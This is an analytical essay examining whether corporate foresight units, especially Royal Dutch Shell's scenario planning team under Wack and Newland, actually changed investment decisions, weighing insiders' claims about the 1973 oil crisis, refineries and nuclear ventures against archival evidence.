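# Did corporate foresight units change what technology firms built?

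## What a corporate foresight unit does and how its influence can be tested

A corporate foresight unit is a group inside a firm that studies possible futures and advises the firm's decision-makers, without running a business line. Large companies have had such groups since the late 1960s. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell has the best-known one, and the copier maker Xerox and the chipmaker Intel have also employed planners or futurists. Shell is not a technology firm in the usual sense, but its unit is the best documented, and others copied its methods. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) cites a US government estimate that 85% of the scenario studies in one survey drew on Shell's process.

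Enthusiasts have written much more about how to run a corporate foresight unit than about whether its work changed what a firm built, funded or abandoned. Chermack wrote in the preface to his guide *Scenario Planning in Organizations* that no other text on the topic covered how to assess a scenario project's impact.

### Who works in a foresight unit

Shell's unit began in 1965 with one long-serving employee, Ted Newland. The company gave him a cubicle at its London headquarters and told him to think about the future, "with no real indications of what was required of me", as he later recalled. By the early 1970s he was working with Pierre Wack, an economist and former magazine editor who had run planning at Shell's French company. Their team was part of the headquarters' Group Planning department and wrote mainly for the committee of managing directors, which ran Shell in place of a chief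 executive.

The early scenario planners included people trained in engineering, physics, economics and sociology, but nobody from a business school, according to *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017), a history based on archives and interviews. Some of them also brought in poets and artists.

Foresight units look for trends, interpret what they mean for the firm, write scenarios, and present the results in reports or workshops. Many firms hire consultants for part of this work. In *Strategic foresight*, Schwarz and Wach (2024) surveyed 400 large companies and found that a slight majority outsourced trend-scanning, while interpretation more often stayed in-house. Reports were more common than workshops, but Schwarz and Wach doubt that reports influence anyone who matters and see them mostly as a way for staff to show that they have done some work. In *Why companies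 must change their approach to corporate foresight*, Schwarz and Kleine (2025) found that 42% of surveyed firms had a foresight unit with its own budget and staff, while 36% gave the work to existing departments, where it competes with other tasks.

A foresight unit normally has no decision right, which is the formal power to approve, fund, delay or block a project. Its staff advise the people who hold that power. Any effect the unit has on a product therefore depends on someone else's judgement, and that person usually has several other reasons for acting.

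### Scenarios, forecasts, roadmaps and laboratories

A scenario is a coherent story of how a firm's surroundings could develop. Planners present it alongside other scenarios as a possibility, not a prediction. In 1995 Shell's team wrote two scenarios. In "Just Do It!", a world of hypercompetition and informal networks, the companies that seized on new technology quickly succeeded. In "Da Wo", Chinese for "Big Me", long-term trust and an active government gave Asia the advantage. Managers were supposed to ask how their plans would fare in both worlds.

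A forecast is a single estimate of a future quantity, such as a price or a sales volume. Wack (1985) reports in *Scenarios* that in the summer of 1981 the median estimate of five prominent forecasters put US economic growth for 1982 at 2.1%, but the economy shrank by 1.8%. Wack accepted that forecasts are often accurate, because the world often stays much the same. He thought this made them dangerous, since they fail when a whole strategy is becoming obsolete. Using several forecasts does not solve this problem. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) distinguishes alternative estimates of one quantity, such as oil at $20 or $40 a barrel, from scenarios, which describe the different paths by which the world might change.

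A technology roadmap is a timetable of technical steps towards a goal already chosen. From the 1990s, chipmakers drew up shared roadmaps of how small chip features would have to be in each coming generation. A research laboratory, unlike a planning office, makes things. Researchers at Bell Labs, for example, built the first transistor in 1947. Firms often run several of these activities at once, sometimes under one executive, so it is easy to credit the planners with an invention that came from the laboratory.

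### Herman Kahn and the origin of scenarios

Scenario planning came out of American preparations for nuclear war. RAND, a think tank that worked for the US Air Force, hired the physicist Herman Kahn in 1947. He specialised in Monte Carlo methods, which estimate the odds of an outcome by running a random process many times, and he learned how much their results depended on the assumptions behind them. In a 1957 survey of RAND's techniques, Kahn and his colleague Irwin Mann separated "statistical uncertainty", which a mathematician can compute, from "real uncertainty", which arises because people start from different assumptions and want different things. A computer could not settle, for example, how a strategist should weigh civilian deaths against military ones.

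Kahn wrote stories to deal with real uncertainty. Each had to explain, step by step, how a hypothetical situation might come about and what each actor could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along. Art Kleiner, a journalist who has also run scenario projects, writes in strategy+business' *The man who saw the future* that Leo Rosten, one of the screenwriters and film-makers Kahn mixed with near RAND's offices in California, suggested the film term "scenarios" for these stories.

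Kahn left RAND in 1961 and founded the Hudson Institute with two colleagues. Within three years they were selling companies packages of reports, newsletters and seminars about the future for $5,000 to $25,000. IBM and Lockheed were among the first customers. *The Year 2000*, which Kahn wrote with Anthony Wiener in 1967, became an unexpected bestseller. In December 1969 the institute launched a study of "the corporate environment", and nearly 100 multinationals sponsored it, including Coca-Cola and General Electric.

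The timing helped because, according to Fosbrook, many corporate planners had by then concluded that their computer-aided forecasts merely extended recent trends and had led companies to spend millions preparing for futures that never came. Shell had such a system, the Unified Planning Machinery, which forecast six years ahead until executives shut it down in the early 1970s. Newland and Wack encountered Kahn's method at Hudson seminars and took it to London. They made one large change, requiring only that a story be plausible instead of attaching probabilities to each outcome, as American practitioners had come to do.

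### Four grades of influence

A claim that a foresight unit mattered can mean four different things. The weakest is reach, where people with the power to decide read the unit's work or sat through a presentation of it. The next is belief, where those people changed their minds about what might happen. The third is decision, where a choice on record (a budget, a board vote, a signed contract) came out differently. The strongest is outcome, where the firm built, sold or withheld something different as a result.

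People often treat appreciation of a foresight unit's work as evidence that it changed decisions, or treat decisions as evidence of outcomes, but one may not lead to the next. Wack wrote that managers clearly appreciated his team's presentations of its 1972 oil scenarios, yet in the following months no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on them. An account based only on the presentations would have judged the scenarios a great success. Decisions can also fail to change what a firm builds, because a board can cut a project one year and restore it the next, or engineers can build the old design because the parts are already on order.

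Decisions also divide into build decisions, which start, fund or ship a product, plant or investment, and stop decisions, which cancel, delay, shrink or restrict one. A single count of "decisions influenced" could hide that a unit is good at influencing one kind and useless at influencing the other. There is reason to expect such a difference, because planners who propose a new product can usually find an executive who wants to run it, while those who propose a cancellation face opposition from an executive who already runs the product and has staff, a budget and promises to customers tied to it.

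Decisions to stop a product also leave less evidence. A product that ships has a launch date, a sales record and usually more people claiming credit than deserve it. A cancelled product leaves at best a line in the minutes, and often nothing, because a manager heard a warning and never proposed it. The staff move to other work, and the firm has little reason to publicise money it nearly spent. Nobody can examine the product later to see whether dropping it was wise. An outside researcher who counts only what is visible will therefore overstate what planners did for new products and miss much of what they prevented, if they prevented anything.

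### Why proof is hard to come by

To say that a foresight unit changed a decision is to say that the firm would have decided differently without it, which nobody can observe. Kleiner's article in strategy+business illustrates the problem. At the height of the dot-com boom, he ran a scenario exercise for an internet service provider. The group came up with four futures, three of them optimistic and one, "Gruel", in which venture capital dried up. He could not get his clients to take Gruel seriously, and the firm did not survive. Had they built up cash and spent less, he writes, "they might still exist today". He may be right, but we can't observe what would have happened if they had listened, and spending less might only have kept the firm going for another year.

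Hindsight also distorts the record. Planners write several scenarios because they do not know which will come closest, and afterwards people remember the one that did. Shell's team issued six in January 1973 and two more that autumn. With eight scenarios, a resemblance between one of them and later events is weak evidence of insight. Kleiner credits Shell's scenarios with advance warning of the 1973 oil crisis, the 1979 price shock, the 1986 price collapse and the fall of the Soviet Union. Wilkinson and Kupers, who interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the operation, report "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating developments better than other companies did. Their judgement is the more careful one because it rests on a comparison with rivals, which Kleiner's list lacks.

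Much of what the public knows about foresight units comes from people who went on to sell the method. Wack worked as a consultant after he retired. Peter Schwartz and Napier Collyns, both from Shell's team, co-founded Global Business Network, a consultancy that specialised in scenarios, and several other Shell planners became management authors. Fosbrook adds that business publishers also had a financial interest in the success of scenario planning, although any direct link to Shell's strategy or profits was questionable. Companies rarely let historians check such accounts. Fosbrook studied how planners described their methods, and not how firms used particular scenarios, because the necessary papers were unavailable.

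This suggests giving extra weight to what the witnesses say against their own interest, though it doesn't mean they are lying. They make a fair number of such admissions, including Wack's figure of one third and the verdict of Wilkinson, a former member of Shell's scenario team, and Kupers, a former Shell executive.

### An invented case: the cancelled factory

Suppose a firm makes office printers. In January its board approves a €300 million factory in principle, based on an estimate that the firm will sell 50,000 machines a year. In March a planner in the foresight unit circulates a scenario in which offices give up paper and sales fall by half. In September the board cancels the factory. Years later the planner tells a journalist that the unit saved the firm €300 million.

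A historian with full access to the company's records would first check the dates. If the finance director was already arguing for cancellation in February, the scenario's influence is doubtful. A distribution list and a meeting diary would show whom the scenario reached. To test whether it changed beliefs, the historian would compare the printer division's own sales estimates from before and after March. If its managers cut the estimate from 50,000 to 25,000 in April and copied the planner's reasoning into the file, the scenario probably changed their minds, but it probably didn't if they made the cut because orders had been falling since Christmas.

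If the September minutes give two grounds for cancelling, weak demand and building bids 40% over budget, the most useful document is the spreadsheet behind the board paper. The historian can restore the original sales figure and keep the higher building cost. If the factory loses money even at 50,000 machines a year, the board had sufficient reason to cancel without the planner. If it makes a profit at 50,000 and a loss at 25,000, the planner's claim is strong. This test is about as close to a counterfactual as company papers allow. A sister division that faced the same bids but never received the scenario would be a useful check.

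The outcome can be judged only from the next two or three years of capital spending. The firm may have built the same capacity in another country, or bought printers from a supplier and sold them under its own name. In either case, cancelling the factory changed little except where the printers were made. The planner's influence also does not depend on having been right. If offices went on printing as before, the scenario led the firm to give up a good factory, but it affected the decision just as much as an accurate scenario would have.

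### Minds and products

Many practitioners would object to judging scenarios by what a firm built because, on their view, planners write scenarios to change how managers think. Shell takes a similar position today. It describes its scenarios as one of many inputs that may influence strategy, and stresses that they are neither a business plan nor a prediction. Wack said his real target was the picture of the world inside a decision maker's head.

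The objection has some merit. A manager who has once imagined a price collapse may react faster when one arrives, and will not think to cite a workshop from four years before. A researcher who searches board minutes for the word "scenario" will miss that influence. But if a change of mind never shows up in a choice, even as a quicker response or an extra clause in a contract, it is hard to tell whether the workshop did more than entertain. Practitioners Wilkinson and Kupers say that Shell's scenarios about a particular project, country or investment led to better decisions, but that its global scenarios did so "only indirectly."

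*A perceptive and persistent pioneer* (2001), a profile of Wack in a management journal, records two tests that he set for any group of scenarios. The first is that managers should not be able to look back and find that the planners had missed an important event. The second is that the scenarios should lead managers to act differently. Wack considered scenarios that fail this second test little more than "interesting speculation".

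The tests conflict. A planner can guard against omissions by writing more scenarios, but each addition makes it harder for a manager to know what to do. Wack set the limit at four. His second 1985 article, also titled *Scenarios*, opens with his reaction to a futurist who had just presented six scenarios, which Wack found beautifully written but impenetrable.

Later writers have looked for the conditions under which scenarios lead to action. Millett (2013), in *Four decades of business scenarios*, found that where scenarios had influenced corporate decisions, the team that wrote them had stayed together to carry out its conclusions. Similarly, Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, write that Shell's later scenarios, though perhaps less brilliant, went deeper because senior leaders were more involved in them. Both accounts are plausible, but when the people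 who write the scenarios also carry out the decisions, it is very difficult to say what the firm would have done without its foresight unit.

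## What Shell's planners say their scenarios changed

Shell's planners wrote the scenarios in London, while managers around the world decided which refineries, tankers and oilfields to pay for. This separation makes Shell a better place to look for the scenarios' influence than a firm where one team does both jobs. Several of the planners have described what happened, including Wack in his two articles of 1985. Jefferson's *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022) goes through the team's internal scenario books year by year. Jefferson joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974, a few months after the oil embargo, and spent just over five years in the scenario group.

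### From the year 2000 to the first scenarios

Newland's first report was about the year 2000. Jimmy Davidson, who had given him the job, became Shell's first overall head of planning in 1967, and the two drew on the expertise of Kahn's Hudson Institute. According to Polytechnique Insights' *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis*, they particularly wanted to test the idea of "eternal growth". Wack writes that an early Shell study found that growth could not go on and that oil would change from a buyers' to a sellers' market. Shell then asked a dozen of its largest operating companies and business sectors to look 15 years ahead. They came to much the same conclusion, that the world would soon have almost no spare capacity to pump crude oil and would depend for extra supply on Middle Eastern producers, who would have good reasons to hold some back.

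Wack, then still in France, tried Kahn's method on two uncertainties. Natural gas might be plentiful or scarce, and France might keep or relax the rules that favoured its national oil companies. Combining these possibilities gave him four scenarios, but they led only to obvious, conflicting strategies. He concluded that combining uncertainties did not help managers unless planners also worked out what was already settled.

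Wack moved to London in 1971, the year the team produced its first full set of scenarios. One continued existing trends. In another, the oil-producing governments tripled their tax on each barrel when their Tehran price agreement with the companies came up for renegotiation in 1975. In the third, economic growth fell by half, and in the fourth, coal and nuclear power took business from oil. Shell's top managers could not act on these scenarios, which set out uncertainties but gave them no basis for judging them. The managers were used to risking $50 million on an exploration project, Wack points out, but there they had geological theory and comparisons with similar rock formations to guide them.

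### Predetermined elements and managers' assumptions

Wack used the term "predetermined elements" for events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to appear. His example was heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows about the rain can predict that something extraordinary will happen at Rishikesh, in the foothills, within two days, and at Benares, far downstream, about a week after the rain.

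In 1972 Shell's planners looked for conditions that already determined what would happen in the oil market. They compared each producing country's reserves with its ability to spend oil income at home. Iran's reserves would grow for about five years and then shrink, so Iran would do better to raise the price than to pump more. The oil companies reasoned that Saudi Arabia would pump 20 million barrels a day by 1985, but at that rate it would earn more than it could usefully spend and would be wiser to leave some oil in the ground. The companies' plans required a country with both huge reserves and a pressing need for money, and the planners could not find one.

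Wack presented six scenarios to Shell's top management in September 1972. According to Shell, people who attended remembered an "enthralling three-hour performance". Three of the scenarios began with a disruption of supply in 1975 and differed in who dealt with it: private companies, governments or nobody. In the other three, the world avoided a disruption, and Wack included them mainly to show managers how unlikely that was. One of these required ten years of low economic growth. In another, everybody muddled through by making timely concessions.

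The third scenario needed three miracles at once. The first was that explorers would find enough new oil in every oil province. Shell's exploration staff gave each province a 30% chance of yielding the reserves required. If there were four provinces and their results were independent, the chance of success in all four would be less than 1%. The second miracle was that producing countries would willingly run down their reserves to suit their customers. Nobody would have spare oil to cover a war, accident or surge in demand, so the third miracle was that none of these would occur. Wack thought these scenarios won him top management's attention because they "destroyed the ground many of them had chosen to stand on".

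The larger refining and marketing companies then tested their plans against two of the disruption scenarios. Wack found that most of Shell's decision centres were still not acting on the work, so he changed his aim. He argued that a report would have no effect unless it changed how managers saw the world. The team therefore designed its 1973 scenarios around managers' worries. Executives who wanted to keep building refineries and tankers were afraid of cutting back for a crisis that never came, so the planners added two "phantom" scenarios in which the crisis came five or fifteen years late. These let the executives estimate how much they would regret having prepared too early. Bringing a new oil facility into service usually took five years, and paying it off took fifteen.

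It is doubtful how far this had worked by October 1973, when Arab producers imposed their embargo. Wack considers the 1973 scenarios a success, but he also writes that if any managers still had doubts, the events of October "soon made them believers." Managers at rival companies lived through the same embargo and could draw the same lesson without a scenario. There was also little time for the scenarios to affect decisions before the embargo. Wilkinson and Kupers place the second group of 1973 scenarios nine months after the January book, about when the war began.

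Another problem with Wack's account of 1973 is that its central image, "the rapids", may date from 1974. He describes Shell as a canoeist who hears white water around the bend. Jefferson says the term first appeared in a scenario book of October 1974 and credits it to a colleague, Gareth Price. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* also gives 1974. Wack may simply have used a later name for ideas the team already held, but readers of his article could easily think Shell's managers had a clearer picture before the embargo than they did.

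Wack thought planners usually failed to change a manager's mental picture. *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* quotes his admission that "more often than not it does not happen."

### The highest price in the January 1973 book

By Shell's figures, crude oil rose from around $2.50 a barrel to $11 within weeks of the embargo. According to Jefferson, the highest price in the planners' January 1973 scenario book was $6.15, in a scenario called "Energy Crisis". That was a little over half the price buyers faced a year later. The planners had also expected the jump about two years later than it came.

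Kleiner, by contrast, writes in strategy+business that during 1972 and early 1973 the planners spread the message that oil could reach $10. They may have said so in conversation, but Jefferson's figure is better evidence because it comes from the planners' own book, written at the time, rather than from a later retelling. Schoemaker and Phadnis write that one scenario anticipated the tripling of oil prices. Wack does mention a tripling in the 1971 scenarios, but of the producing governments' tax on each barrel.

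The planners had nevertheless raised their price estimates considerably. Jefferson notes that in January 1971 a Shell study had put oil at no more than $2.75 in 1975 and $3.50 in 1985. Two years later the planners' top figure was more than twice as high. The remaining error hardly mattered for some decisions, because a manager who expected oil at $6.15 already had reason to expect slower growth in demand and to put off a new refinery. It would matter more to someone deciding whether to buy a coal mine or a reactor, since the value of either depends on how expensive oil becomes.

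Jefferson also recalls telling Shell's chairman, Sir David Barran, before joining Shell himself, that oil would reach $10 to $12 a barrel. If he remembers correctly, an economist outside Shell forecast the price more accurately than its scenario team did, which would count against the view that only scenarios could have prepared the company. But he published this recollection half a century later, when the actual price was well known.

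The planners also disagree about whether Shell was ready for the recession that followed. Wack says the planners simulated an oil shock before, during and after an ordinary downturn, and that this led Shell to prepare for a much more serious decline than it would otherwise have expected. Jefferson says he found the growth and inflation estimates circulating when he arrived in January 1974 too optimistic, and told his colleagues so.

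### Refineries and the claim of billions

The best-known financial claim about Shell's scenarios is that the 1973 set brought gains "running into the billions of dollars", because the company sold refineries and other installations or decided not to replace them. Shell makes this claim in a booklet marking 40 years of its scenarios, but it names no refinery and gives no breakdown of the sum. Mind Tools, a publisher of management training, repeats the claim, but it does not provide independent confirmation because its source is a 2002 book by Kees van der Heijden, who became head of Shell's scenario team in 1988.

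Calculating such a gain would take a good deal of information. Suppose Shell sold a refinery in 1974 for $100 million, and by 1978 the same plant would have fetched only $40 million. If Shell would otherwise have kept the plant until 1978, it gained $60 million from the scenarios, before counting any profit or loss from running the plant in between. If the managers would have sold it anyway once demand fell, Shell gained nothing from them. The gain from not replacing a plant is even harder to calculate, because someone has to guess what the replacement would have cost and how much it would have lost.

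Mind Tools adds that Shell rose within a year from the seventh most profitable oil company to the second. Cancelled refineries cannot explain much of that rise. Wack said a facility took five years to bring into service, so a refinery cancelled in early 1973 would not have opened until about 1978. Cancelling it would have saved cash in the meantime but done little for profits in 1973 or 1974. Quick sales of old plants could have helped, if Shell sold enough of them.

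Wack himself claims less about refining. Before the crisis, Shell's companies had generally aimed for a higher share of upgrading in their refineries than competitors had. Upgrading turns heavy oil into lighter, more valuable products such as petrol, and Shell was already doing it before the scenarios. Wack's team questioned whether one policy could suit every country, since the energy shock would affect each so differently. Shell went on to give its national companies more independence, which Wack believes helped it adjust faster. This changed who made the decisions, and it could have led to more upgrading in one country and less in another.

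Wack reports that after the September 1972 presentation, top management extended scenario planning to the central offices and the larger operating companies, and agreed to advise governments informally about what the team saw coming. Neither decision concerned a plant. Kleiner writes that the organisation also began to recover the everyday thrift it had lost during two decades of rapid growth. This is believable, and the savings may have been large in a company of Shell's size, but ordinary thrift leaves few records that anyone could trace to a scenario.

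Shell plausibly kept or built fewer refineries than it would have without its planners. The claim about the billions is much less well supported. Even Shell acknowledges in the same booklet that the scenarios more often shaped the thinking behind a decision than pointed to a specific threat.

### Coal and nuclear power

In 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomic, a reactor business owned by the American company Gulf Oil. The business had a high-temperature, gas-cooled reactor. Coal and nuclear power had featured in Shell's scenarios since 1971, when the team described a world in which both took a much larger share of the energy market. Jefferson connects the purchase to this early work. He also quotes Davidson, who recalled that the work of Newland's small team had "resulted directly" in Shell's move into both fuels.

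This purchase is the clearest decision about what to build that a senior insider credits to Shell's scenarios. Davidson had an interest in showing that his department mattered, but the purchase reflected poorly on it. Jefferson calls the purchase costly. Shell concluded that it could not build the reactor profitably at realistic prices, and Gulf bought back the half share in 1981.

The team's own view of nuclear power changed between 1975 and 1978. In June 1975 the planners complained that programmes for alternative energy consisted "largely of empty words and paper tigers", because governments and utilities were delaying or cancelling nuclear plants and had done little about coal. In January 1976 they still expected nuclear power to supply nearly half of electricity by 1990, though they added a "nuclear disappointment" case. That May they projected that nuclear power would triple by 1980.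 In 1978 they decided that nuclear plants took too long to build for nuclear power to advance significantly. Jefferson says some people had seen this problem as early as 1971.

The planners may have helped Shell to leave the reactor business, but Jefferson gives a commercial reason for the exit, and by 1978 anyone who followed the industry could see the delays. The evidence that the planners influenced the purchase is stronger, because Davidson says outright that they did. But Gulf had owned the business before Shell's purchase, so an oil company did not need Shell's scenarios to find nuclear power attractive.

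The purchase also shows how a manager can turn a scenario into a bet. The team had offered the world of coal and nuclear power as one of four possibilities, and half of a reactor company was worth having mainly in that world. One can defend the purchase as insurance against a decline in oil, but Jefferson does not suggest that the planners worked out how much Shell should pay for that protection.

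### Talking Shell out of expansion

Jefferson makes a narrower claim for the team than Davidson does. He thinks it had a major influence on refining, chemicals and some other fields, but mainly by reducing "ill-founded optimism for heavy investment".

Jefferson's example from chemicals dates from 1975. Shell's markets seemed to be recovering from the recession, and its chemicals business was considering a major expansion. Jefferson told the chemicals planners that the encouraging signs came from customers who were rebuilding their stocks. Such a customer might use 100 tonnes a month but order 120 until its warehouse is full. Its orders would then drop back to 100, leaving a plant built to supply 120 partly idle. He says he convinced the planners, with some help from his team's medium-term scenarios.

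A similar argument arose in 1981, when senior managers were encouraging the refinery planners to produce reasons for expansion. Jefferson, by then in a planning post at Shell's European organisation in The Hague, argued against expansion with a scenario called "Hard Times", in which the oil price rose sharply and later fell. He reports that he succeeded. In later posts he used similar thinking to support Shell's exit from part of its British bitumen business. He also used it to justify buying less Soviet crude for a Swedish refinery, because the Soviet exporters hurried or delayed their tankers depending on where they thought prices were going.

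These stories are better evidence than the claim of billions. Each gives a rough date and concerns a particular business, and the two about expansion include people who wanted to spend the money. In 1981, senior managers were applying pressure, and the refinery planners would probably have written the case for expansion if nobody had objected. The stories' main weakness is that Jefferson is both the only witness and the hero. He also does not say how much spending Shell avoided or whether it built the same capacity later.

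It is also unclear how much the scenarios contributed to his arguments. A good economist could have noticed in 1975, without a scenario, that customers were restocking. The bitumen plant was old and in bad condition, which may have been reason enough to leave. The London team cannot take all the credit for "Hard Times", because Jefferson's European office issued its version in November 1979, 16 months before Group Planning published a scenario of that name.

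The introduction to Wack's first article also credits the scenarios with a decision Shell made in 1981. Other oil companies were stockpiling crude after war broke out between Iran and Iraq, but Shell sold its excess before prices collapsed. This example at least includes a comparison with rivals who had seen the same war, but it concerns trading rather than what Shell built.

### What the planners disputed among themselves

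The team often disagreed about which of its own scenarios to believe. In October 1974 it offered "New Belle Epoque", a return to the kind of peace and prosperity that Europe seemed to enjoy before the First World War, and "World of Internal Contradictions", which had low growth and persistent trouble. According to Jefferson, Wack and Newland took "New Belle Epoque" seriously, but the rest of the group thought the second scenario more realistic. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* later praised the second for going against the general expectation of a quick recovery, and reported that many managers adapted their decisions to it. If Jefferson is right, Shell owed this success more to the junior members of the team than to its famous leaders.

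He goes further and calls Wack and Newland "incorrigible optimists". In his view, they paid too little attention to the dangers in the Middle East before the Iranian revolution of 1979 and the second oil shock, and prepared too late for the subsequent collapse in oil prices. On a flight in March 1976, he had a hunch that the Shah of Iran would fall. Hans DuMoulin, who ran the energy analysis, was the only member of the team who agreed with him. By June 1978, a scenario book included the possibility of a coup in Iran or Saudi Arabia.

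The record supports Jefferson on some points but not all. In "Relapse", one of the 1977 scenarios, conflict in the Middle East shook the world economy, so the planners had not entirely missed the danger. Kleiner reports that in 1982 Newland recited "Humpty Dumpty" to the managing directors to warn them that OPEC, the oil producers' cartel, would fall apart. The 1982 and 1984 scenarios included a sharp fall in the oil price, possibly to $18 by 1986 or 1987. Jefferson's office had included a fall in its 1979 scenario. The complaint that Wack and Newland were slow is therefore more convincing than a claim that they never saw the collapse coming. Jefferson's account is also as open to hindsight as those of the people he criticises, since he remembers being right about the oil price, the recession, the Shah and the collapse.

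Davidson sided with Jefferson in a 2011 email to him, calling Wack a wonderful presenter but insisting that the work "was not a one man show" and that the people who had done the research and much of the thinking deserved credit. The two men also agree on the link between the scenarios and nuclear power, which makes that claim harder to dismiss as one person's boast.

Planners can say what they argued and often how their audience reacted, but they know less about why managers then acted as they did. For example, a manager who had already decided to delay a refinery could cite a scenario as the reason.

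Wilkinson and Kupers recount that Wack, in his retirement presentations to the managing directors in 1981 and 1982, compared annual strategic planning to a rain dance, which has no effect on the weather but gives people a way to explain whatever happens next. He believed scenarios could help a company avoid this kind of ritual. Yet by the time he left, according to Kleiner in strategy+business, he had concluded that scenarios alone were not nearly effective enough at changing managers' "mental maps". He spent his last year at Shell travelling the world in search of something better and came back with a single cryptic diagram. Shell based a set of workshops on it but could not make them last.

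## What archives and outside researchers found at Shell

Shell's staff first published articles about their scenarios in 1979 and 1980, and neither article mentions Pierre Wack. In the first, Hans DuMoulin of the scenario team and his colleague John Eyre presented scenarios as a "methodology for coping with uncertainty" and used them to set out possible levels of oil supply and demand. The second began as a lecture at Harvard Business School by André Bénard, one of Shell's managing directors. He argued that ordinary supply-and-demand calculations no longer worked for oil, and that scenarios were better than forecasts at making people think about the future. Fosbrook points out that none of these men treated scenario planning as unconventional. Yet by the 1990s business readers knew Wack as a mystic whose visions had saved the company.

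### How Wack became a sage

Fosbrook traces this change to a small group of people, most of whom had something to sell. In the late 1980s Harriet Rubin, an editor at the New York publisher Doubleday, was starting Currency, a line of books for executives bored by ordinary management writing. She planned a companion magazine and commissioned Art Kleiner, who later retold the story in strategy+business, to write for the pilot issue. They considered articles on General Motors, Dow Chemical and the railway company Amtrak. Napier Collyns, who was doing public relations for Shell in New York and had co-founded the consultancy Global Business Network, suggested an article on Wack.

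The magazine did not survive, but Global Business Network reprinted Kleiner's 1989 article and gave it to its clients. Kleiner then ghostwrote *The Art of the Long View* (1991) for Peter Schwartz and *The Living Company* (1997) for Arie de Geus, another former Shell planner. He also worked on Peter Senge's bestseller *The Fifth Discipline* (1990), which held up Shell's planners as a model. Because Kleiner had a hand in all four, they did not independently confirm the story, though readers would naturally have thought they did. Academics relied on Kleiner too. According to Fosbrook, the historian Fred Turner took his account of scenario planning entirely from another of Kleiner's books.

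Wack did study with spiritual teachers in Paris and India, but later scholars read too much into this. They connected his search for "remarkable people" with the mystic George Gurdjieff, who had used a similar phrase as a book title. Wack told Kleiner in an interview that there was "nothing mystic" about it, and that he meant unconventional people who were acute observers.

This is convincing as a history of Wack's reputation but weaker as evidence about whether Shell acted on the scenarios. Wack claimed in his 1985 articles, four years before Kleiner wrote about him, that the scenarios had affected Shell's decisions, so Kleiner and Rubin cannot have invented that claim. DuMoulin and Eyre also had little reason to name their team's leader in a methods paper for energy economists.

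Fosbrook relies mainly on admissions by insiders to assess the scenarios' influence. In their book on the Shell scenarios, Wilkinson and Kupers concede that the evidence of a direct connection to strategy is "circumstantial, at best". Some former employees told them that the scenarios contained little that was not in the Financial Times, and Shell came close to abolishing them at least three times. Others at Shell complained that the scenarios had wasted very large sums "by encouraging a race down blind alleys". This last complaint is evidence of influence, because scenarios that everybody ignored could not have wasted much money.

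### The evidence in Wack's papers

Turnbull (2022), in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*, welcomes Fosbrook's account but disagrees with part of it. He worked through Wack's papers in Oxford and government records in the British National Archives, and he writes that the forecasts "did in fact influence the company". He gives no reference for that sentence, so readers have to gather the evidence from the rest of his article. The evidence is that Shell warned governments of a coming crisis and invested in businesses other than Middle Eastern oil.

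Wack, a Shell planner, left a note saying that the company's leaders had "decided to warn Consumer Governments". Government minutes in the National Archives confirm that Shell gave such a warning, and they are much better evidence than Wack's memory because they were written at the time. On 5 October 1971 Shell's chairman, Sir David Barran, met the prime minister, Edward Heath, who heard that there would be "a major world energy crisis between ten and twenty-five years from now".

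But the minutes support Group Planning's reputation more than Wack's. In 1970, before Wack moved to London, Barran asked the department to forecast the oil industry's prospects up to 1985. Its staff predicted that demand would double and that the sellers would probably form a cartel. Wack presented his first London scenarios in June 1971, and by Turnbull's own account they made little impression on his colleagues. The presentation that established Wack's reputation came eleven months after the meeting with Heath. The warning was also badly wrong about the date, since the crisis arrived in two years.

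Sources also disagree about the date of a retreat at a monastery in Lurs, in the south of France. Turnbull writes that Wack and Newland set out to frustrate Shell's executives there for four or five days, until the executives were ready to accept the scenarios, and that the decision to warn governments followed. He places the retreat before September 1972, but Fosbrook dates it to May 1974. If the later date is right, the retreat could not have led to the warning that Shell gave in 1971. Wack's papers, which two former members of Shell's scenario team gave to Oxford, may not settle the question because many of the documents have no date or author.

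The evidence on investment is more mixed. Turnbull dates Shell's diversification from 1967, when Newland warned that producing countries might nationalise their oil and that other fuels might overtake oil. Besides its reactor venture, Shell invested in uranium enrichment, fuel cells, South African coal mines and the mining group Billiton. Turnbull adds that spending on geophysics as part of this effort helped Shell and its partner Esso discover the Brent oil field in the North Sea in 1971. If he is right, the discovery was probably the most valuable result of the planners' warnings.

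However, Fosbrook dates Shell's entry into nuclear power, coal and metals to the mid-1960s, before Newland had reported. Fosbrook also cites P. W. Beck, a later planning director of Shell UK, who blamed ordinary growth forecasts for the whole energy industry's heavy investment in nuclear power and chemicals. Companies without Shell's planners were evidently making similar investments. In the North Sea, Shell and Esso had been sharing risks since 1959, and BP found the large Forties field a year before Shell and Esso found Brent. Newland's report may have strengthened the case for diversifying, but Shell would probably have diversified a good deal without it.

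### Shell's scenarios in the British government

Turnbull makes a stronger case that the planners influenced the British government. They reached it mainly through Victor Rothschild, who had recently retired as Shell's research director when he took charge of the Central Policy Review Staff, a think tank that served Heath and his ministers. Rothschild thought Shell's forecast was "dynamite". In a November 1971 briefing, he called for more coal, more nuclear power and faster development of the North Sea. Heath shelved it because he was waiting for an energy study from the Department of Trade and Industry and worried that Rothschild's pessimism would confuse his ministers.

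Rothschild's staff tried again in May 1973 with a report containing three scenarios. Oil rose from $2.20 a barrel to $3.75 in EASY, $6 in SCARCE and $9 in CRISIS. Rothschild's team included people from Shell, and the method was clearly Shell's. But the team did not simply copy Shell's prices, since $9 was nearly 50% higher than the top figure in Shell's own scenario book of January 1973. The Department of Trade and Industry kept predicting that oil would become cheaper.

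Shell's planners also wanted the company's customers to use less oil. They reasoned that if consuming countries could show they had alternatives, OPEC would have less power over them, and their own governments would have less reason to take control of the oil business. Ian Read, a Shell employee on loan to Rothschild's think tank, led a study of energy saving. But the idea did not come only from Shell. Rothschild proposed the study after a trip to the United States, where research on energy saving had impressed him. The argument that high prices would bring about most of the saving came partly from Harry Johnson, an economist at the London School of Economics.

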